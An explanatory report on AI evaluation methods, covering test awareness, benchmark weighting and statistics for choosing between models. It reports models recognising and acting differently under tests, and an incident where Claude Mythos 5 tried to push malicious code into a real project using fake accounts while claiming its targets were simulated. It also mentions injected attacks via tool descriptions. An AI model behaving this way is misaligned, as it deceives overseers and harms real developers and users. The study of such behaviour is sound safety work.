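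A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the study also measured how often GPT-5.2's written reasoning discussed how someone might be checking or grading it. This happened in 62 to 76% of alignment tests, which look for deception and similar behaviour, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. In simulated deployment, all three of the study's awareness measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their real-world rates.

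Newer models may be even more likely to suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported on tests of unreleased models, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of cases in one test the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

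In its own audits, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether the model acted on the possibility that it was being tested, rather than only considering it. As cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. This fits the idea that awareness grows with capability, but three models from one company aren't enough to establish it. The main criticism in the post is that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

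A model's ability to recognise tests could greatly affect its safety ranking. In a hypothetical example, two models never misbehave when they suspect a test. Model A misbehaves in 2% of cases otherwise and recognises half of all tests, so its measured rate is 1%. Model B misbehaves in 10% of cases otherwise but recognises 96% of tests, so its measured rate is 0.4%. B therefore ranks as safer, although it would misbehave five times as often with real users.

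Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. The agents came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use.

Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were being tested, which made no significant difference to the models' results. Telling the models what the test measured changed their results substantially, in one direction if the information was correct and in the other if it was false. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed a test's purpose wrongly. For example, a model that thinks a test rewards finishing the job might ignore a warning that it would heed for a real customer.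 Researchers therefore can't use how often models mention being tested to decide how far to adjust the models' scores, or even in which direction.

Without such an experiment, a better score is hard to interpret. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's developer. Newer models behaved better when tested, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the improvement, but only better training would make the models safer after release.

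One response is to make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell from records of real use. Williams and colleagues tried to do the same for coding agents, whose work can involve hundreds of steps on a real computer system. They had a language model imitate the system's responses and gave it the original project files, earlier responses and read-only access to some services. A second model then tried to tell the simulated work from the real work. It mistook the simulated work for real work 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. A more capable model might still notice differences that this one missed.

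It may become harder to measure whether models recognise tests, because researchers often rely on the reasoning a model writes out. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. A model with this ability might also recognise a test without mentioning it. Some of the graders in the deployment simulation also read the model's reasoning, so their counts of dishonesty could become less accurate for the same reason.

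### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review prepared with help from over 100 experts, concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. It cites evidence that models more often distinguish tests from real use and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release. The report calls the difference between how systems perform in tests and in use the "evaluation gap".

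That evidence shows how a test could mislead, but not how well test results predict behaviour in use. The deployment simulation study, which appeared five months after the February review, supports the review's concern about tests that models can recognise and offers a partial remedy. But the review's warning is about dangerous capabilities, which a sample of everyday chats may never reveal.

### Turning failure rates into expected harm

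Most developers can't replay a million private conversations, but they could weight the results of ordinary benchmarks by how often each kind of request occurs. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on simple proportions, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. They propose the formula

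expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They illustrate it with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an old, small model, and shares of requests from WildChat. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for these figures.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Expected failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
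| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

Categories with refusal rates above 80% can therefore still have very different numbers of failures. Yu and colleagues report results of about 1,150 and 120 for the last two categories, which match the formula only if the two categories' shares of requests are swapped. Which category looks like the bigger problem depends on which share belongs to which.

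Weighting can also change which model looks safer. Suppose model X fails on 10% of violent requests and 1% of sexual ones, while model Y fails on 2% and 3%. Y has the lower unweighted average. But with the shares in the table, X would produce about 138 failures per 100,000 requests and Y about 194, so X would be the safer choice. A company whose users rarely make sexual requests would need its own weights and might still prefer Y.

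The formula assumes that a model fails on real requests as often as on the benchmark's prompts, which is unlikely when the designers chose difficult ones. In OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the prompts about violence and 5.7% of those about hate. In real use, cases involving hate were nearly three times as common as those involving violence, at 39.0 and 13.7 per 100,000 replies. Part of that reversal could come from how often users raise each subject, which weighting would correct, but part may come from the difficulty of the test prompts.

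Williams and colleagues tried to correct for both by fitting a line relating test results to real rates for each category. They had only three earlier models to fit it to, and its predictions were sometimes far off. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

Expected harm also depends on how serious each failure is. Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying likelihood by severity, as safety engineers do, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels they use. Benchmark scores cannot show how much weight each kind of failure should get, and the choice of weights can affect expected harm more than the test results do. With the figures in the table, failures on self-harm and on sexual content would contribute equally to expected harm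 if each self-harm failure were counted as about 800 times as bad as each sexual content failure.

### Tests for failures too rare to count

A difficult test can be useful even if its results correlate weakly with everyday misbehaviour, because some failures are so rare and serious that developers need to find them before any user does. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. If a failure never appears among 700,000 sampled conversations, its true rate could still be as high as one in 230,000 (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have more than 400 cases daily.

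Stress tests look for failures by putting a model in dangerous, tempting or deliberately confusing situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing, in which testers actively search for bad behaviour, separately from fixed tests and deployment simulation. Users may never recreate the exact situation in a stress test, so its failure rate does not predict how often the model will fail after release. A better measure of the test's value is how many serious problems it finds that the developer would otherwise have missed.

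Evaluation awareness casts doubt mainly on good results. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss, even when the model reasons that nothing in the test is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often argued, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, whether or not the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

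## Testing a score difference on a shortlist of models

A company that has narrowed its choice to between three and six models can test the differences between them in seven steps.

1. Name the criterion and the smallest difference in it that would change the decision.
2. Collect benchmark scores that one evaluator produced under one protocol.
3. Check that the benchmark separates the candidates.
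4. Find the slope and scatter that link the score to the criterion.
5. Turn the gap between two candidates into a probability that the higher scorer is also better on the criterion.
6. Run a small trial on the company's own tasks.
7. After adoption, compare the results with what the trial predicted.

### Before comparing the scores

The smallest difference that matters depends on costs. Suppose one model costs $2 more per job than another, and each failed job costs $40 to repair. The more expensive model pays for itself only if its failure rate is at least five percentage points lower (2/40). If each repair cost $400, a difference of half a point would be enough, but a trial would need about 50,000 tasks to detect it reliably.

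Scores from different evaluators can differ for reasons unrelated to the models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. The software for one benchmark cut off every answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its answers came back empty. Fixing the problem raised its score by 85.9 points. When the team ran all the benchmarks with standard settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one of them. The ten included small specialist models, so rankings on a shortlist may move less. Even so, a buyer should take all the scores from one evaluator's table instead of collecting them from each developer's announcement.

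A paired comparison is best for the third step, but it requires question-by-question results. Without them, the buyer can use the rule that two models scoring near 80% on SWE-bench Verified must differ by about 3.5 points to be told apart. The saturation index is only a rough screen. If the benchmark doesn't separate the candidates, the buyer can go straight to a trial.

### From a score gap to a probability

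*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* gives SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores for 34 entries from ten developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026. It calls them all frontier models, although their SWE-bench scores range from 16.8% to 80.9%. Suppose a buyer knows two models' SWE-bench scores and wants to predict which scores higher on GPQA. This example illustrates the calculation, but because GPQA is itself a benchmark, it doesn't show how well SWE-bench predicts paid work. Most of the scores were reported by the models' own developers, so they don't meet the one-protocol rule.

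The line that best fits the 34 entries is

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

and the scatter around it is 8.2 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 on SWE-bench and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.6, a gap of 1.3 points.

1. Multiply the gap by the slope to get the expected difference on GPQA: 1.3 × 0.513 = 0.67 points.
2. Multiply the scatter by √2, because both models can deviate from the line: 8.2 × 1.414 = 11.6 points.
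3. Divide the first result by the second: 0.67/11.6 = 0.058.
4. Look up the share of a bell curve that lies below 0.058 standard deviations above its average. It is 52%.

Opus 4.5 did lead on GPQA, by 87.0 to 74.1, but the SWE-bench gap was almost no evidence that it would. The table repeats the calculation for larger gaps.

| Gap on SWE-bench (points) | Expected gap on GPQA (points) | Chance that the higher scorer also leads on GPQA |
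|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.7 | 52% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 59% |
| 10 | 5.1 | 67% |
| 20 | 10.3 | 81% |
| 30 | 15.4 | 91% |

The calculation assumes that the relation is a straight line, that the scatter around it follows the same bell curve at every score, and that the two models' deviations from the line are unrelated. It also treats the slope as exact. The paper describes its margin of ±0.08 on the slope as a 95% interval, but refitting the line to the published scores gives a standard error of 0.087, which makes the 95% interval about 0.34 to 0.69. Across that interval, the 91% for a 30-point gap ranges from 81% to 96%, while the 52% barely changes.

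A model's developer can matter more than a small gap in SWE-bench scores. Among the paper's core set of models, Google's scored 5.5 points above the line on average and Anthropic's scored 6.9 below it. If a Google model and an Anthropic model had equal SWE-bench scores, the Google model would be expected to lead by about 12 points on GPQA, far more than the 0.67 points associated with a 1.3-point SWE-bench gap. But these averages can go out of date quickly, and Claude Opus 4.6 was already 3.5 points above the line. The paper also reports predictions for four developers' models, each made from a line fitted without that developer's models. The average error was 9.2 points, compared with about 6.5 implied by a scatter of 8.2, so the probabilities in the table are probably too confident for a developer outside the panel.

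Scores also depend on the effort setting. The paper lists GPT-5.4 twice, with the same SWE-bench score of 77.2 but GPQA scores of 84.2 at standard effort and 92.0 at very high effort. That 7.8-point difference is as large as the line predicts for two models 15 points apart on SWE-bench.

### The same calculation among the leaders

Seventeen of the 34 entries scored at least 74 on SWE-bench, a group more like a buyer's shortlist. Among them, the correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.21, compared with 0.72 for the whole panel. The slope is almost unchanged at 0.53, and the scatter is smaller, at about 5.1 points. The restriction ratio is 0.12, which alone would lower the correlation to about 0.13, so the low correlation is not evidence that SWE-bench tracks GPQA less well among the top-scoring models. But the slope's standard error is 0.62, so it could easily be zero or twice as steep.

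With these figures, a 1.3-point gap gives a 54% chance that the higher scorer also leads on GPQA, so the buyer's choice of line barely changes the answer. In a direct count of the 133 pairs from this group with different SWE-bench scores, the higher scorer also leads on GPQA in 78, or 59%.

### How many tasks a private trial needs

In a private trial, every candidate does the same tasks, which the company draws at random from its recent work. The people who normally judge that work grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks. Combined with the rule from Wang that the variance of a paired difference is about p(1 − p), it becomes

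n = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the models' approximate success rate and d is the difference to detect. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for significance.

| Difference to detect | Tasks needed near 80% success | Tasks needed near 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,395 | 2,180 |
| 5 points | 502 | 785 |
| 10 points | 126 | 196 |
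| 20 points | 31 | 49 |

Giving each model different tasks would roughly double these numbers.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which is just enough to detect a five-point difference between models that score near 80%. But in the example above, a model with a five-point lead on SWE-bench has only a 59% chance of also leading on GPQA. A private trial with 500 tasks would be no more precise, but it would directly measure the performance that the benchmark is used to predict.

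Few companies have 500 suitable tasks, but a company can make a reasonable choice without a statistically significant result. If one model's true success rate is five points higher, at around 80%, it will finish ahead in about 71% of trials with 20 tasks, 81% with 50 and 89% with 100, counting a tie as half. A 50-task trial would therefore identify the better model about as often as a 20-point lead on SWE-bench identified the model with the higher GPQA score. The comparison is loose, because the trial figures assume a five-point difference. With a smaller difference, the company would pick the wrong model more often, but the mistake would matter less.

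Comparing more models requires more tasks, because each extra pair is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Three models make three pairs and six make 15. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of pairs raises the number of tasks needed to detect a five-point difference between scores near 80%, from about 500 for two models to 670 for three and 910 for six. Dropping the weakest models after a short first round and then comparing the remaining two on new tasks usually takes less testing.

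Running one candidate twice also helps. If the two runs differ by six points, a six-point lead over another model is weak evidence of a real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model.

### Making a trial cheaper

Agent trials can be expensive. Ndzomga reports that running one agent on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks cost a median of $163 and a maximum of $1,600. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index. At that rate, 500 tasks would cost more than $13,000.

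Repeating each task helps when tasks are scarce but extra attempts are easy to run. If two-thirds of the variance in the paired difference comes from models giving different answers on different runs, four runs per task reduce the number of tasks the company needs from 500 to about 250. Each model then makes 1,000 attempts instead of 500.

When grading is the main cost, the company can have every candidate answer every task but grade only the most informative answers. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts by treating every model as equally likely to be the best. It then picks the task where the answers of the models most likely to be best differ most, has a person supply the correct answer, and raises the probability assigned to the models whose answers were closest to it. In the best case across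 23 datasets, the method found the best model with 81.8% fewer graded tasks than the strongest alternative. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) applies the idea to tasks that arrive one at a time and reports a best-case saving of about 72%. Because the graded tasks are not a random sample, the winner's success rate on them doesn't show how often it will succeed on ordinary work.

Ndzomga's method instead keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents solved, and it mostly preserved agents' rankings. It needs full results from at least five to ten earlier agents, so it suits a company that repeats its trial whenever new models appear. It failed on SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks were in that range.

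### Checking the choice after adoption

The winner of a trial usually does somewhat worse afterwards, because the best of several scores tends to include some luck. If six models each have a true success rate of 80% and attempt the same 100 tasks, the winner will score three to four points above that rate on average. A larger fall suggests that the trial tasks were easier than the real work, or that the graders were more lenient than clients.

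Suppose the winner succeeded on 80 of 100 trial tasks, but clients accept only 280 of its first 400 jobs, or 70%. The standard error of that ten-point difference is 4.6 points, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it. But the runner-up's success rate might have dropped just as much, so the result doesn't show that the company chose the wrong model. To find out, the company could send a random tenth of its jobs to the runner-up. It should also record each model's version and settings, because otherwise it could mistake the effect of a developer's update for a bad original choice.

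### Adapting the procedure for safety

For safety, the criterion should be a specific harm and the way it would happen. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) hid identical attacks either in the data that a tool returned to an agent or in the tool's description. Ranking models by whichever route was more dangerous for each, instead of by returned data alone, changed the order of 15 of 78 pairs. A company whose agent will use tools from outside suppliers therefore needs to test both routes. It should keep the results separate, because averaging unlike tests can hide the harm that matters most.

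A fair comparison uses the same scorer, with identically worded instructions, for every candidate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge model, all with the same definition of harm. The judge then graded six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. The safest and least safe models were the same under every version, but GLM-5 scored as safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under some versions and less safe under others. Zhang had no human judgments to show which version was most accurate.

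Even a fixed scorer can make different errors on different models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes two equally vulnerable systems whose measured rates of successful attacks are 46 and 60%, only because the judge makes different mistakes on their answers. People should therefore check a sample of each model's answers. If the judge catches a share t of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the true rate is

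true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

With a measured rate of 12%, the true rate is 8.2% if t is 0.90 and f is 0.05, but 12.8% if t is 0.80 and f is 0.02.

### What a clean result can establish

A candidate model can pass every safety test and still have a nonzero failure rate. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives for medical trials. When n is above about 30, the bound is close to 3/n. A model with no failures in 50 trials could therefore still have a true failure rate of about 6%, and one with none in 300 could have a rate of 1%.

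*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model passes all 520, the bound puts its failure rate below 0.57%, which helps rule out common failures. But a model that fails once in 10,000 requests would also pass all 520 about 95% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

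The bound also requires independent trials. If the 520 requests came from templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 153 independent requests. The upper bound would then be roughly 2%.

The trials must also represent real use, or the bound applies only to the test. Kaur found that the prompts within AdvBench and a similar benchmark resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts might still resemble real attacks, but there is no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. A developer can get closer to ordinary use by replaying real conversations, but most buyers don't have enough of them. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well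 as how many patients they followed and for how long.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes far more trials than setting an upper bound on one. An evaluator needs about 4,670 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. A skilled search for failures, or campaign, can be more efficient. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One campaign that finds no harm is then as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a failure in a test that distinguishes a failure rate of one in 1,000 from half that. However, a campaign in which an expert adapts each attack to the previous answer counts as only one trial, however many prompts it contains.

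### Common mistakes and how to spot them

People often cite a correlation from a wide panel to justify a choice between close competitors. Readers can spot this mistake by checking whether the panel's scores vary far more than the shortlist's. In the SWE-bench example, the full-range correlation of 0.72 implies that the higher scorer on SWE-bench also leads on GPQA in about 76% of pairs, but among the leading entries it did so in only 59%.

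Some analysts correct a correlation for the narrow range of scores and then use the corrected figure to choose a model. Correcting the leading group's correlation of 0.21 to the full panel gives 0.87, which implies that the higher scorer leads in 84% of pairs. The correlation actually found in the full panel is only 0.72, so the correction was inaccurate as well as irrelevant to choosing within the leading group. Readers should be suspicious of a high correlation reported without the uncorrected figure.

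Counting several settings of one model as separate cases makes a result look more certain than it is. Two signs of this are a table with more rows than distinct models and an uncertainty interval that widens sharply when the analyst keeps one row per model. Counting repeated runs as separate cases causes the same problem in a private trial, because ten runs of 50 tasks give 500 results but cover only 50 tasks. The *evalci* software avoids this by resampling each task together with all its runs.

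Reports that treat a tie as proof of equality usually say "no significant difference" and give no interval. If two models each succeed on 40 of 50 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +11 points. To claim that the models are equally good, the company must choose a margin before the trial, such as five points, and show that the whole interval lies within it. The standard equivalence test, which uses a 90% interval, needs about 550 tasks to show this for a five-point margin when two equally good models each succeed on about 80% of tasks. With fewer tasks, the company can still choose the cheaper model for its price, but it can't claim that the trial showed the two were equal.
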